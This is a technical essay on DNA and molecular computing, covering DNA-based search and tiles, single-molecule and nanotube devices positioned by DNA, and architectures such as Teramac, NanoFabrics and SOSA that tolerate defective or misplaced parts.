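The great early attraction of DNA computing was that a test tube holds an enormous number of molecules, which all react at the same time. Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, started the field in 1994 when he used DNA to find a route that visits each of seven cities once and uses only certain one-way connections.

Adleman gave each city a random sequence of 20 bases. He designed the strand for each connection so that it joined the second half of one city's sequence to the first half of the next. When he mixed the strands, they linked up into a huge number of random routes. He then copied only the routes with the right start and end, kept those that were seven cities long, and checked for one city at a time, discarding the routes that lacked it. Any DNA that remained encoded a correct route. The laboratory work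 took about a week, whereas a person can solve the same puzzle by hand in minutes.

The method doesn't scale, because it has to make every candidate answer before it can filter out the wrong ones. If each yes-or-no choice in a problem is encoded in 20 bases, 70 choices give 2⁷⁰ candidates, and one copy of each would weigh about 0.9 kilograms. With 80 choices the DNA would weigh a tonne, and with 100 choices more than a million tonnes. Parallelism therefore allows only a few dozen extra choices before the amount of DNA needed becomes impractical. An ordinary computer faces the same exponential growth if it tries every answer, but it can often use an algorithm that skips most of them.

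Adleman's approach also needs more laboratory steps as the problem grows, which is one reason Winfree turned to tiles that do many logical steps in a single reaction. Tiles also work in parallel, since each seed can carry a different input, but their total speed is low compared with a chip's. A millilitre of the mixture that Woods and colleagues used has enough tiles for about 6 × 10¹³ layers of seven gates. Spread over a day, that is around five billion gate operations a second. A chip with a billion gates, each switching a billion times a second, performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. Matching that chip would take about 200,000 litres of the mixture, plus the work of reading out the answers.

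DNA's parallelism therefore doesn't make up for its slowness, either in search or in plain logic. Better chemistry could improve these figures a good deal, but for general computing it would have to close a gap of many orders of magnitude.

### What researchers want it for

Most people who build these systems don't hope to compete with chips. In the Kavli Foundation's *Computer Scientists Create Reprogrammable Molecular Computing System*, Winfree said nobody should expect DNA computers to start replacing silicon. "These are rudimentary computations," he said, but they can teach researchers how simple molecular processes carry out algorithms. Boing Boing's *Breakthrough programmable computer made from DNA running chemical software* (2019) quotes his aim as learning to build computation into chemistry to "control what chemistry does".

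Some of the comparisons with chips don't apply if the goal is to control matter. A chip can calculate a pattern in nanoseconds but can't put molecules in place, while a DNA tile does both in the 17 seconds it takes to attach. So far the tiles have formed patterns on tubes that all have the same shape, and Doty calls controlling the shape the next big challenge. He points to a proof that one fixed set of tiles could build any finite shape if the user encoded a program for that shape in the seed. Other groups use DNA structures as scaffolds, including for electronic parts.

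Speed also matters less inside a body or a blood sample, where the inputs are already molecules. Caltech's *DNA-based neural network learns from examples to solve problems* mentions medicines that could adapt to an infection as it changes and a bandage that learns from signals in the skin to speed up healing, though both are distant hopes.

Diagnosis is closer to practical use. Lv and colleagues built a DNA circuit that classifies kidney samples as cancerous or healthy from the levels of three microRNAs, short RNA molecules that help control genes. They trained the decision rule on an ordinary computer, using patient data. The circuit correctly classified all 23 test cases, 18 cancerous and 5 healthy, within two hours. The test used synthetic RNA in a clean solution, mixed to match the patients' data. In separate experiments, the gates also worked in cell culture, and the part that detects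 the microRNA worked in a solution containing blood serum.

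## Can self-assembly build electronic circuits?

DNA can position electronic parts, but nobody has yet built a whole circuit with it or any other kind of self-assembly. A group at Oxford has used DNA to hold a single molecule between two metal contacts, and other groups have used it to line up carbon nanotubes for transistors. In both cases the wiring came from lithography, and electrons rather than DNA strands carry the signals.

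### Why molecules are hard to wire

Molecules are appealing partly because chemists can make identical copies of them. In *Molecular Electronics*, Heath and Ratner (2003) contrasted this with silicon wires 5 nm thick. At a typical level of doping, only about one in ten crossings between such wires would contain a dopant atom, so transistors that relied on those atoms would differ unpredictably. Chipmakers have since largely avoided the problem by leaving the transistor's channel undoped.

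The difficulty is getting current in and out. Lithography resolves about 10 nm, whereas a contact to a molecule has to be right to within less than 0.1 nm, according to Helmi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable, reproducible platform for molecular electronic technologies*. That is less than the width of most atoms. The tolerance is so tight because electrons usually cross a small molecule by tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets them pass through a barrier they don't have the energy to climb. The conductance G (current per volt) then falls exponentially with the distance l:

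G = A·e^(−βl)

Here A depends on the contacts and β on the barrier. In the Oxford group's empty gaps, the barrier was about 3.2 electronvolts. At that height, widening the gap by 0.1 nm cuts the current by a factor of about six, and widening it by 1 nm cuts it by a factor of nearly 100 million.

The contact can also hide what the molecule does. Heath and Ratner explain that charge flows between the metal and the molecule until they reach equilibrium, which can create an extra barrier at the junction. Chemists like to attach molecules to gold through a sulphur atom because the bond forms easily, but it isn't necessarily the best electrical contact. In 2003 theorists could barely predict how a molecule's energy levels would line up with the metal's, although a small shift in this alignment changes the current a great deal.

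Most researchers get around this by making contacts at random and keeping the ones that work. Some pass a strong current through a thin metal wire until it breaks, and hope that a molecule bridges the gap. Others push a sharp metal tip into a surface and pull it away, repeat this thousands of times, and look for the most common conductance. Helmi and colleagues put the yield of the broken-wire method at 1% or less, though one of their captions gives a few per cent for conventional techniques. The tip method is more reliable, but each contact lasts only until the tip moves away.

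These methods have at least shown that single molecules can work as components. Nanowerk's *Computing beyond silicon may depend on circuits built molecule by molecule* (2026) describes molecular switches whose conductance changes about a hundredfold when light hits them, and a molecular diode that conducts over 4,000 times better in one direction than the other. The first molecular transistor, reported in 2000, used a ball of 60 carbon atoms and carried about 300 times more current when on than when off. Some groups are trying to make the contacts less delicate. Tokyo Tech (2025) reports a switch in which a voltage grows a silver filament that connects a molecule to its electrode, and the opposite voltage breaks the filament.

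### One molecule between two gold particles

Helmi and colleagues used lithography for coarse positioning and DNA for fine positioning. Their molecule was a porphyrin with a zinc atom in the middle, from the same family as the rings in Ulmer's imagined wire. They attached a different DNA strand to each side so it would fit into a piece of DNA origami in only one place and one orientation.

The origami measures 45 × 36 × 10 nm and has a hollow on each of its two large faces. A gold particle 60 nm across, coated with short DNA strands, settles into each hollow. A single layer of DNA helices, about 2 nm thick, separates the two particles, and the porphyrin passes through this layer. The sulphur atoms at its ends are 2.4 nm apart, so they can touch the gold on both sides. The thickness of a DNA helix therefore sets the width of the gap, which lithography could not control accurately enough.

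The gold particles are large enough to connect to wires made by lithography. The group spread the assembled pairs on a silicon wafer with an insulating surface and looked for good ones with an electron microscope. They recorded each one's position and orientation, then used an electron beam to draw a pattern for the gold wires that would connect it to larger contacts.

They also made devices without the porphyrin, to check that the DNA wasn't carrying the current. In 79 of these, the resistance was typically around 100 billion ohms. A version with three layers of DNA and a gap of 6 nm conducted even less. Of the 67 devices with a porphyrin, 27 behaved like those without it, while the other 40 conducted much better, with a typical resistance of about 800 million ohms. Other researchers had found nearly the same conductance in similar porphyrins with the moving-tip method. This is good evidence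 that the current in those 40 devices went through the molecule.

A success rate of 60% is a great improvement on 1%, but it excludes failures in earlier steps, because the group wired only pairs that already looked well formed under the microscope. It is also far too low for a circuit in which every part has to work, since ten such devices would all work only about 0.6% of the time. The working devices also varied in conductance by a factor of about three in either direction.

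The devices are also not yet switches. Each has two terminals and lacks gain, which is the ability of a small signal to control a larger one. Every stage of a logic circuit loses some of the signal, so the circuit needs gain to restore it to full strength for the next stage. Helmi and colleagues have proposed, but not built, a transistor that responds to single electrons. It would add a third gold particle and a ribbon of linked porphyrins as a control electrode.

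They measured the conductances at 2 kelvin, near absolute zero. Tunnelling depends only weakly on temperature, and the devices survived repeated warming to room temperature, so the molecule would probably still conduct in a warm machine. The high resistance may be a bigger problem. A wire five micrometres long has a capacitance of roughly a femtofarad, so charging it through 800 million ohms takes almost a microsecond, or more than 2,000 cycles of a 3-gigahertz processor. Such devices would have to drive only their immediate neighbours, or work in parallel.

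The device isn't small either. Lying flat, its two gold particles take up about 120 × 60 nm before any wiring, nearly as much as a one-gate-wide section of Intel's smallest logic row. To save space, molecules will have to connect directly to one another, with gold only where signals enter and leave. Finding and wiring every device individually would also be impractical on a large scale, since a billion devices would take more than 30 years at one per second.

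Arzhang Ardavan, one of the Oxford physicists, has published a plan for tackling these problems, *Building the bridge to molecular technologies* (Ardavan, 2025). It is a pitch for up to about £50 million, so its promises should be discounted somewhat, though Ardavan openly describes the field's record as "50 years of promise but little significant progress". He proposes, among other things, attaching the molecular packages to prepared places on a wafer, and connecting molecules inside a package so that each needs fewer outside wires. The first two products would be a three-terminal quantum device and a biosensor, neither of which is an ordinary logic circuit.

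### Films instead of single molecules

A simpler option is to cover an electrode with a film one molecule thick and put a second electrode on top. Molecules cover the whole electrode, so none has to be positioned individually. *Engineering Molecular Rectification* (2026) notes that such films give up precise positioning of single molecules but make more uniform devices that are easier to mass-produce.

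The simplest circuit to build this way is a crossbar, in which one set of parallel wires crosses another with the film in between. Each crossing can store a bit. Heath and Ratner show crossbars with 64 crossings, from work at Hewlett-Packard. The film was made of rotaxanes, molecules in which a ring can slide between two resting places along a rod. Moving the ring is supposed to change the current.

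In 2007 James Heath's group at Caltech and Fraser Stoddart's at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced a 160-kilobit crossbar memory. It had 400 silicon wires crossing 400 titanium ones, with neighbouring wires about 33 nm apart. Many of the crossings were faulty, so the researchers tested them and used software to avoid the bad ones. According to Nanowerk, the memory also degraded and had "switching ambiguities".

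It was unclear whether the rotaxanes did the switching at all. In 2004 researchers at Hewlett-Packard had reported that films of three very different molecules, including a simple fatty acid with no ring to slide, switched in much the same way between platinum and titanium electrodes. They concluded that the switching came from the electrodes or from the surface where the electrodes met the film. Heath's group used silicon for one set of wires, partly to avoid such effects. They also found that the switched state faded at a rate that depended on temperature, as expected if a ring had to slide back. So the rotaxanes may well have done the switching in Heath's devices. But a change in current isn't enough to establish this, so researchers also need to test a film that shouldn't switch.

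The wires in that memory were extraordinarily close together in 2007. Today the lowest wires on Intel's 18A chips are just as close.

A newer method gives much better yields. MIT's *Turning molecules into reliable electronic devices* describes how researchers used ordinary chipmaking processes to make pairs of metal electrodes separated by a small gap on a chip, then added molecules in a solution. As the liquid evaporated, capillary forces (which also draw water up a narrow tube) pulled the flexible top electrode down onto the molecular layer, and the attraction between the surfaces held it there. The researchers made over 1,000 devices, and on average 96% of those on a chip worked. The devices survived tens of thousands of electrical cycles without visible wear.

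The MIT group also connected some of its devices into a memory array, which is closer to a circuit than the Oxford device. But conventional manufacturing produced the electrodes and the layout, and only the last movement, which closes the gap, was self-assembly. Each device contains a layer of molecules rather than a single molecule.

### A chip with 16,000 molecular sensors

Roswell Biotechnologies, a company in San Diego, put large numbers of single molecules on a working semiconductor chip. In January 2022 it reported 16,000 sensors on one chip, according to MIT Technology Review's *This startup wants to make electronics out of single molecules*. Each sensor has a wire made from a chain of amino acids, with a probe molecule attached. When the probe binds its target, such as an antibody or a strand of DNA, the current changes.

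Roswell begins with a chip that already has tiny electrodes, then applies a voltage that pulls the molecules out of solution and into place. This takes less than ten seconds, whereas earlier methods took hours or days. The sensors avoid most of the problems that a molecular processor would face. Because the silicon circuit underneath reads each sensor separately, no molecule has to switch another. The sensors also do something that silicon can't do alone, so they don't have to be smaller or faster than transistors.

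Even so, investors did not rush to invest. Roswell had raised over $60 million, but the month after it announced the result, it cut nearly half its workforce. Nils Walter, a chemist at the University of Michigan who co-founded a company working on a rival kind of sensor, thought the chip would need hundreds of thousands or millions more sensors to be more marketable.

The chemist James Tour, an adviser to Roswell, had tried the more ambitious route in 1999, when he co-founded a company to make computer memory from single molecules. Five years later flash memory had taken the market and Tour had left the business. He told MIT Technology Review that the technology they were competing against had kept improving.

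### Nanotubes in DNA trenches

Carbon nanotubes avoid part of the contact problem. A nanotube is a rolled-up sheet of carbon, typically about a nanometre wide but long enough for lithography to put a metal contact on each end. Some nanotubes are semiconductors, and they might make better transistors than silicon at very small sizes. A good transistor would need several tubes side by side, evenly spaced and no more than about 10 nm apart, but in ordinary films the tubes cross and bunch together.

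In *Precise pitch-scaling of carbon nanotube arrays within three-dimensional DNA nanotrenches* (2020), Sun, Shen and colleagues solved this with a block of DNA that has parallel trenches in its surface. Short single strands stick up from the bottom of each trench, and the nanotubes are wrapped in matching strands. The block and the wrapped tubes are both negatively charged, so they repel each other. A tube that lies straight in a trench can bind to enough strands to overcome the repulsion, but a crooked one can't and drifts away. Once a tube is in place, it covers the strands beneath it and repels other tubes.

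The group reduced the spacing from about 24 nm to 10.4 nm by changing the width of the trenches and walls. At the smallest spacing, the distance between neighbouring tubes varied by less than 2 nm in total. The tubes pointed within two degrees of the intended direction, and over 95% of the complete trenches contained a properly aligned tube. These figures are much better than those for any single-molecule device, and an occasional empty trench doesn't necessarily make a transistor fail, because its other tubes still carry current. But the blocks varied in size, so a block could hold from 4 to 15 tubes.

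The first transistors performed poorly. Sun and colleagues removed the DNA by heating it, which left a residue around the tubes. In the same year, a second group with some of the same members, Zhao, Chen and colleagues, avoided this problem in *DNA-directed nano-fabrication of high-performance carbon-nanotube field-effect transistors*. They fixed the tubes to the wafer with metal bars, washed the DNA away, and only then added the electrodes and the insulating layer for the gate. The main measures of performance improved more than tenfold over earlier transistors made with biological templates. Transistors made this way carry 4 to 15 microamps per tube, over ten thousand times the current through the Oxford molecule at 0.3 volts.

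Zhao and colleagues also lined up arrays across an area a centimetre wide by letting the DNA blocks settle into cavities in a plastic layer. The transistors had channels as short as 100 nm, about seven times as long as Intel's gates. The 10.4 nm spacing is between tubes inside one transistor, so it isn't comparable with the distance between gates on an Intel chip, which is measured from one transistor to the next. Using DNA to arrange the tubes improves the channel here, but it doesn't reduce the space that the contacts and gates take up.

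### Putting the parts where the circuit needs them

The cavities in the plastic illustrate a general way to combine self-assembly with lithography. In 2009 a team from IBM and Caltech made sticky patches on a wafer, each the size and shape of one triangular piece of origami. Between 70% and 95% of the patches held a single triangle. The triangles were typically within 10 or 20 degrees of the intended direction, depending on the surface.

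That would probably be accurate enough for the Oxford device. Turning the package by 10 to 20 degrees would move the centre of each 60 nm gold particle by only about 5 to 11 nm. Lithography could then print the same wires at every site, without anyone searching for the devices with a microscope. If the two yields multiplied, roughly half of the sites would have a working device. Nobody has yet combined the two methods in this way.

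DNA structures can also grow upwards from a patterned surface. *Scalable fabrication of Chip-integrated 3D-nanostructured electronic devices via DNA-programmable assembly* describes origami frames that attach to DNA on small gold areas and grow into three-dimensional lattices. The researchers coated the lattices with silica and tin oxide, and the device produced a current in response to light, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Scalable Device Fabrication using DNA Self-Assembly*. This is an electronic device with a self-assembled interior, but the interior is a repeating lattice, like a crystal, and a processor needs different connections in different places.

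Researchers can make wires by using DNA as a mould for metal. Earlier work used gold, and *DNA mold-based fabrication of continuous silver nanostructures* (2025) extends the approach to silver. The wire has to be continuous because gaps between metal particles make it conduct badly. In *3D DNA Origami-Enabled Molecularly Addressable Optical Nanocircuit* (2025), a DNA barrel holds gold particles and dyes in chosen positions, but the "circuit" acts on light and has no electrical wiring.

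The missing step is to join many different parts into a circuit in which the DNA determines the connections. Robinson and Seeman proposed such a circuit in 1987, with a DNA scaffold holding both wires and switches, but nobody has built one.

### Heat in the factory

Some steps in chipmaking are also too hot for organic molecules, which break down above about 200 °C. Chipmakers deposit some materials at 300 to 600 °C and anneal chips (heat them to repair or activate the material) above 400 °C. Nanowerk reports these figures from "Molecular electronic devices based on atomic manufacturing methods", a review in the journal *Microsystems & Nanoengineering*. The review proposes making the conventional wiring first and adding the molecules only in the last stages. The MIT and Roswell devices were both made in this order.

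This works for one layer of molecules on top of a chip. A stack is harder, because every layer of wiring above the first molecules has to go on at a temperature they can survive. The transistors at the bottom tolerate more heat, but *Ferroelectrics Hybrids* still puts the limit at about 500 °C for anything added above finished circuits. The review suggests adopting the vertical connections that chipmakers already use to join stacked layers. Manufacturers could perhaps make the layers separately and bond them at a low temperature, but they would then have to line up the connections.

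The review's potential density of 10¹⁴ devices per square centimetre deserves caution. That is one device per square nanometre of chip, an area smaller than the cross-section of a DNA helix. A single flat layer could not fit the contacts and wires into that space, so reaching this density would require many layers. For existing flat arrays of molecular films, the review gives 10⁹ to 10¹² devices per square centimetre.

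### Self-assembly that helps lithography

The kind of self-assembly that chipmakers have taken most seriously uses block copolymers, and it isn't meant to replace lithography. Block copolymers are chain molecules with two chemically different halves, which repel each other like oil and water but can't move far apart because they are joined. When a manufacturer spreads the polymer on a wafer and warms it, the halves separate into tiny stripes or dots. The length of the chain determines their spacing. An etching step can then remove one half and leave the other as a mask.

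Without guidance, the polymer's stripes curl like a fingerprint. In directed self-assembly, lithography prints widely spaced guide lines, and the polymer fills in the stripes between them. If the guide lines are 100 nm apart and the polymer's natural spacing is 25 nm, the pattern ends up with four times as many lines as lithography printed. The polymer can also smooth the rough edges of printed lines. Intel and the Belgian research institute imec have tested directed self-assembly for repairing patterns printed with extreme ultraviolet light.

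The polymer's chemistry determines little more than the spacing of the pattern and whether it forms stripes or dots, which isn't enough to specify a circuit. A chip needs lines that stop, turn and connect in particular places, so lithography has to supply the guide pattern and then cut the finished lines. Stray defects are also a problem, since one misplaced stripe can short two wires.

DNA contains much more information and can make more varied masks. Shen, Sun and colleagues, in *Three-dimensional nanolithography guided by DNA modular epitaxy*, etched silicon through DNA masks and obtained lines 16.2 nm apart, with the smallest features about 7 nm wide. They estimated that this was about 50% smaller than lithography could then achieve. Lithography has since nearly caught up. ASML gives a resolution of 8 nm for its newest machines. Resolution here normally means half the distance from one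 line to the next, so these machines should be able to print lines about 16 nm apart.

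## Can a computer work if many of its parts are faulty or misplaced?

A computer can work with many faulty parts if it has spares and a way to outvote or avoid the bad ones. In the 1990s Hewlett-Packard built a computer out of ordinary silicon chips. It had about 220,000 defects but ran some tasks 100 times faster than a good workstation. Comparable designs for self-assembled hardware exist only as calculations, simulations and small imitations on silicon.

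Without spare parts, a large self-assembled computer would almost certainly fail. If a machine needs N parts and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole machine is right with probability p^N. At one error in 3,000, roughly the rate for the best DNA tiles, a structure of 10,000 parts comes out perfect about 3.6% of the time. For a structure of a billion parts, the probability is less than 1 in 10^140,000. An even chance of making a billion parts without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in 1.4 billion.

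*A Defect-Tolerant Computer Architecture* (Heath, Kuekes and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two problems. Some parts are faulty when they are made and stay faulty, while others usually work but occasionally make an error during a calculation. Testing can find the permanent faults, but only redundancy during the calculation can deal with the occasional errors.

### Outvoting the errors

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how much redundancy a computer needs to work reliably with faulty parts. In his model, every component gives the wrong output with probability ε each time it operates, and errors build up unless something corrects them. For example, if ε is 0.5%, a bit stored by passing it round a loop has only a 68% chance of being right after 100 cycles. Gács (1986) studied the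 same problem in grids of simple cells and concluded that a reliable machine must actively maintain its stored information, which requires massive parallelism.

The simplest remedy is to build three copies of a circuit and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The component that takes the vote can also fail, so the new error rate is

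η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With ε at 0.5%, one vote reduces an error rate of 5% to about 1.2%, and a second reduces it to 0.54%. The error rate can't fall below ε, because a single component produces the final answer. If ε is above 1/6, the error rate drifts towards 50% despite repeated voting, where the output is no better than a coin toss.

A whole circuit is harder to protect, because most of its components combine different signals instead of comparing copies of the same one. Von Neumann's rigorous construction works only if ε is below 0.73%, and it roughly triples the number of components for every step, so a calculation 160 steps deep would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components.

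Von Neumann therefore proposed a second scheme, called multiplexing, which replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle stands for 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and for 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. Each logic gate is replaced by N gates, each taking one wire from each input bundle. He used NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1.

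Errors in the two input bundles add up at each gate, so two more layers of NAND gates follow to reduce them. Each layer pairs the wires at random. Suppose 10% of the wires in a bundle wrongly carry a 1. About 1% of the pairs then consist of two 1s, so 99% of the first layer's outputs are 1. In the second layer, about 98% of the pairs consist of two 1s, so about 2% of the final wires carry a 1.

This works if ε is below 1.07% and the bundles are large enough. For ε = 0.5%, von Neumann gives the following chances that a multiplexed gate malfunctions in one operation. A later editor recalculated them from von Neumann's formula and got values up to about five times higher, but this makes little difference to the bundle size needed.

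| Wires in a bundle | Chance of a malfunction |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

His example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. It would need bundles of 14,000 wires. He called this impractical with the technology of the time, but thought it might suit much smaller components, such as neurons.

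Molecules are small enough for this scheme, but with the clean-up layers it still replaces each gate with 3N gates, or 42,000 in this example. Carter hoped for at least 10¹⁵ switching elements in a cubic centimetre. If each were a gate with an error rate of 0.5%, the cubic centimetre would do the work of about 24 billion reliable gates, which is comparable with a large silicon chip today. The scheme also assumes that errors are independent, so it would not help if one broken power line disabled a whole bundle.

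### Teramac

Redundancy of this kind is wasteful against permanent defects, because the machine keeps using parts that always fail. Finding the bad parts once and avoiding them is more efficient. Hewlett-Packard's researchers did this with Teramac, a computer made of 864 identical FPGAs. Each chip contained six-input lookup tables and switches that set the connections between them. The researchers used the tables on 256 of the chips and only the wiring on the rest.

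Teramac's builders deliberately used cheap, faulty parts. Only 217 of the FPGAs had no defects, and the foundry gave them the others, which it would normally have thrown away. Half of the modules that connected the chips had also failed the manufacturer's tests. Overall, 3% of Teramac's 7.67 million wires, switches and other resources were defective, but about 10% of the logic cells in the chips used for processing didn't work, and 10% of the signals between chips were unreliable.

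To find the defects, the researchers connected groups of lookup tables into circuits that generate long, seemingly random strings of numbers, then sent the strings around the machine by many different routes. An early mistake changes everything after it, so even a rare error is easy to see. If the right string arrived, every part on the route was probably good. Otherwise, they tested the same parts again in other combinations. For example, if two failed tests had only one switch in common, that switch was probably faulty.

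An ordinary workstation ran the first tests and recorded the faulty parts in a database. The compiler, the software that turns a design into switch settings, then avoided those parts. The compiler set every switch in the machine with a single instruction of 300 million bits. Heath and colleagues report that the time needed to find the defects grew only in proportion to the number of wires and switches, which is encouraging for building much larger machines.

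Teramac could also cope with misplaced parts. Because of wiring mistakes in the modules, nobody knew exactly what was connected to what until the tests were done. This didn't matter, because the compiler needed only a record of which connections existed, whether or not they were intended.

Teramac needed a great deal of wiring to provide so many alternative routes. In practical circuits, a region with n devices usually has between n^(1/2) and n^(2/3) wires leading out of it, a pattern called Rent's rule. One of Teramac's logic chips counted as 1,792 devices and had 336 wires leading out of it, whereas the upper end of the rule gives about 148. Heath and colleagues estimated that the machine might have worked with up to half of its wires defective.

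That estimate depends on how the parts fail. A switch stuck open loses one connection, but one stuck closed can disable an entire row or column of gates. Some parts also had to be perfect, including about 7% of the area of each FPGA and 4% of the wires in each module. These parts distributed the clock signal and carried data out for testing, and the designers gave them extra redundancy.

Heath and colleagues accepted that Teramac's approach could not compete economically with ordinary chips, because so much of the hardware went unused. The lookup tables could take up less than 10% of the silicon area. They thought this might change if chip factories became too expensive and chemists learned to make parts very cheaply.

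### Nanowire grids on a silicon chip

*NanoFabrics* (Goldstein and Budiu, 2001) applies Teramac's approach to molecular parts. It proposes grids of self-assembled nanowires with a molecular switch at each crossing, much like the crossbar memories that other researchers were making. A silicon chip underneath, made by lithography, would provide the power, clock and outside connections.

The basic unit, a nanoBlock, takes in three bits and outputs three. It can't invert a signal because it has diodes but no transistors, so every circuit has to compute both its answer and the inverse. The signals also weaken as they pass through the diodes. A molecular latch would restore them, but Goldstein and Budiu had tested it only in simulation.

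Each nanoBlock would be more than a micrometre across, large enough for the manufacturer to put it in a known position on the chip, so only the positions of the defects would be unknown. Since no part of the grid can be trusted at first, the silicon chip would contain a small tester. An outside computer would combine this tester with parts of the grid to make test circuits. As it found working nanoBlocks, it would use them to replace more and more of the tester. Eventually the tested regions could test the rest of the grid, many regions at a time.

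The computer would then load a program by setting the switches. A higher voltage than the grid normally uses would turn a molecular switch on or off. Setting one block would take about 300 clock cycles, and a cluster of 128 blocks about 38,000. If the chip had 750,000 clusters and set 1,000 at a time, setting them all would take about three seconds at 10 MHz.

A typical circuit would use only about 20% of the grid's switches, and the wires inside a block are interchangeable, so the compiler could often avoid a bad switch by swapping two wires. But like Teramac, the grid needs most faulty switches to fail open. Goldstein and Budiu suggest adjusting the chemistry to favour open switches, even if this produces more defects overall.

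The simulations estimated the area and speed of ordinary programs laid out as circuits. The programs fitted on a square centimetre, but many spent most of their time waiting for data from distant memory, especially when signals travelled slowly. Every part worked in the simulations, so they did not test how many defects the grid could tolerate. The case for defect tolerance rests on the grid's layout and on what Teramac had done.

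Mapping the defects may be the harder part. A square centimetre would have around 10¹¹ switches, so a list with one bit for each would take 12.5 gigabytes before compression. Every chip would also need its own version of every program, or at least its own layout of a standard processor. *Self-Healing Wire-Streaming Processors on 2-D Semiconductor Nanowire Fabrics* (2006) presents a rival design that builds redundancy into the circuits, partly to avoid the need to access every crossing and map its defects.

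### Nodes with random connections

A group at Duke University went further and gave up control over where the units are. *A Defect Tolerant Self-organizing Nanoscale SIMD Architecture*, by Patwardhan, Johri and colleagues, describes SOSA, a machine made of small circuits, called nodes, on DNA grids. Each node would have about 10,000 transistors on a grid three micrometres square. It could store 32 bits, do simple arithmetic and exchange signals with up to four neighbours. DNA would place the transistors precisely within a node, but the nodes would land at random, facing any direction, and self-assembled wires would join them into an irregular network.

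The machine organises this network when someone switches it on:

1. A metal contact connects the silicon electronics to one node, the anchor, which sends a short message to its neighbours. The message includes a small test.
2. A node that passes the test remembers which neighbour the message came from and sends it on to the others. If the message arrives again by another route, the node ignores it. A faulty node passes nothing on, so it drops out of the network.
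3. The remembered directions form a tree that leads from every working node back to the anchor. A node never learns its physical position, only the way back.
4. More messages then travel along the branches and group the nodes into processors. In the simulated machines, a 32-bit processor had 18 nodes: 16 that held two bits of each number, one that marked the start and controlled the group, and one at the end that stored the last carry.
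5. The processors form a ring, in which each can pass numbers to the next. Nodes left over from an incomplete processor go unused.

An outside controller sends one instruction at a time through the tree, and every processor carries it out on its own data. The nodes don't store a program. For an addition, each node adds its own bits and passes the carry to the next node. The processors don't share a clock, so some can still be waiting for an instruction that others have finished.

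In simulations of encryption, SOSA tolerated up to 30% defective nodes, although it slowed as defects increased. Beyond that, the network broke into pieces too small to be useful. Networks with few connections per node generally break up this way. Even a perfectly regular square grid loses its large connected region once about 41% of its nodes are removed at random. In another test, Patwardhan and colleagues gave the machine 30% more nodes than it needed to multiply two 32 × 32 tables of numbers. With 20% of the nodes defective, the calculation took only about 8% longer.

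Choosing the nodes after testing them makes a large difference. If each processor had to use 18 particular nodes and 30% of nodes were bad, only about one processor in 600 would work.

But the 30% refers to whole nodes, and each node has 10,000 transistors. If one bad transistor ruins a node, no more than about one transistor in 28,000 can be bad if at least 70% of the nodes are to work. At one in 3,000, the error rate of the best DNA tiles, only 3.6% of the nodes would work, as in the opening calculation. The transistors would therefore have to be about nine times more reliable than those tiles. Hardware as unreliable as Oxford's single-molecule devices would need spares inside each node or a map of individual devices.

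In their simulations, Patwardhan and colleagues also assume that a faulty node goes silent instead of sending wrong messages. They leave errors during a calculation for later work, and their running times exclude the time needed to organise the network.

SOSA did well on tasks that apply the same operation to a lot of data. A version with the same area as a Pentium 4 processor would carry out 940 million encryptions a second, compared with the Pentium's 3.9 million. But it could not match the Pentium at sorting, and Patwardhan and colleagues say it is not a general-purpose computer. Numbers have to travel around the ring one step at a time, and each link carries only one bit per exchange.

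### Other ways to do without a layout

SOSA's nodes find their way back to the anchor by a method similar to one from amorphous computing, which Harold Abelson and colleagues at MIT described in 2000. They imagined large numbers of tiny processors scattered at random, perhaps mixed into paint, all running the same program and exchanging messages only with nearby processors. One processor sends out a message with a counter, and each processor that receives it adds one and passes it on. The lowest count a processor receives gives its approximate distance from the source. With counts from several sources, it can estimate its position, and the program can make its behavior depend on that position. Losing some processors does little harm as long as messages can get around the gaps.

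The Cell Matrix, by Lisa Durbeck and Nicholas Macias, is a regular grid of cells, each containing a small lookup table. A cell can send data to its neighbour and rewrite its neighbour's table, so a working region can test the cells next to it, load circuits into the good ones, and continue outwards. This removes the need for a central controller that can reach every cell. But almost every cell needs the circuitry for rewriting its neighbours, which takes up space and can itself be faulty.

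Ferdinand Peper and his colleagues in Japan designed asynchronous cellular automata, in which each cell changes its state according to a few simple rules and the states of its neighbours, but at random moments instead of in step with the other cells. The circuits are patterns of cell states, designed to give the right answer however long each signal takes. This would suit self-assembled parts that vary in speed, and it avoids having to send a clock signal to billions of cells. Circuits that tolerate delays do not necessarily tolerate wrong states, so the group also developed versions that store the cells' states in error-correcting codes.

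All these designs are fine-grained computers made of identical units. They keep the machine programmable and move the design work into the software and the unit, which must be complicated enough to test itself, pass on messages or accept a new function. Because someone still has to design the unit, they aren't an answer to Conrad's case for giving up design.

### What the tolerance costs

Some of this overhead appears even in silicon. Smaragdos, in *An Adaptive Defect-Tolerant Multiprocessor Array Architecture*, designed a four-core processor that can work around defects. It needed about 69% more area than the ordinary version and an estimated four to five times as much power without advanced power-saving methods. Test programs took 1.5 to 3.8 times as long, depending on the number of defects.

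A molecular machine could tolerate wasted area if its parts were small and cheap enough. If molecular switches took up a hundredth of the space of silicon ones and the machine used only a tenth of them for logic, it would still fit ten times as much logic into the same area. Losses of power and time are harder to make up, because a longer route around a defect uses more energy and delays the signal, however cheap the parts are.

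The connections to the outside don't shrink with the parts either. In SOSA, a metal contact disables the several nodes it covers and communicates through just one. More contacts would speed up loading and reading, but each would disable more nodes and have to connect to the silicon. NanoFabrics avoids some of these problems by putting silicon circuits under the whole grid, so the manufacturer still needs a chip factory.

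### How today's chips cope with defects

Conventional chips have a far lower defect rate. A mature manufacturing process might leave about one fatal defect per ten square centimetres. A large AI processor of eight square centimetres, with 80 billion transistors, would then have 0.8 fatal defects on average, or around one per 100 billion transistors. That rate is some 30 million times lower than the error rate of DNA tiles, and about 45% of such chips would have no fatal defects.

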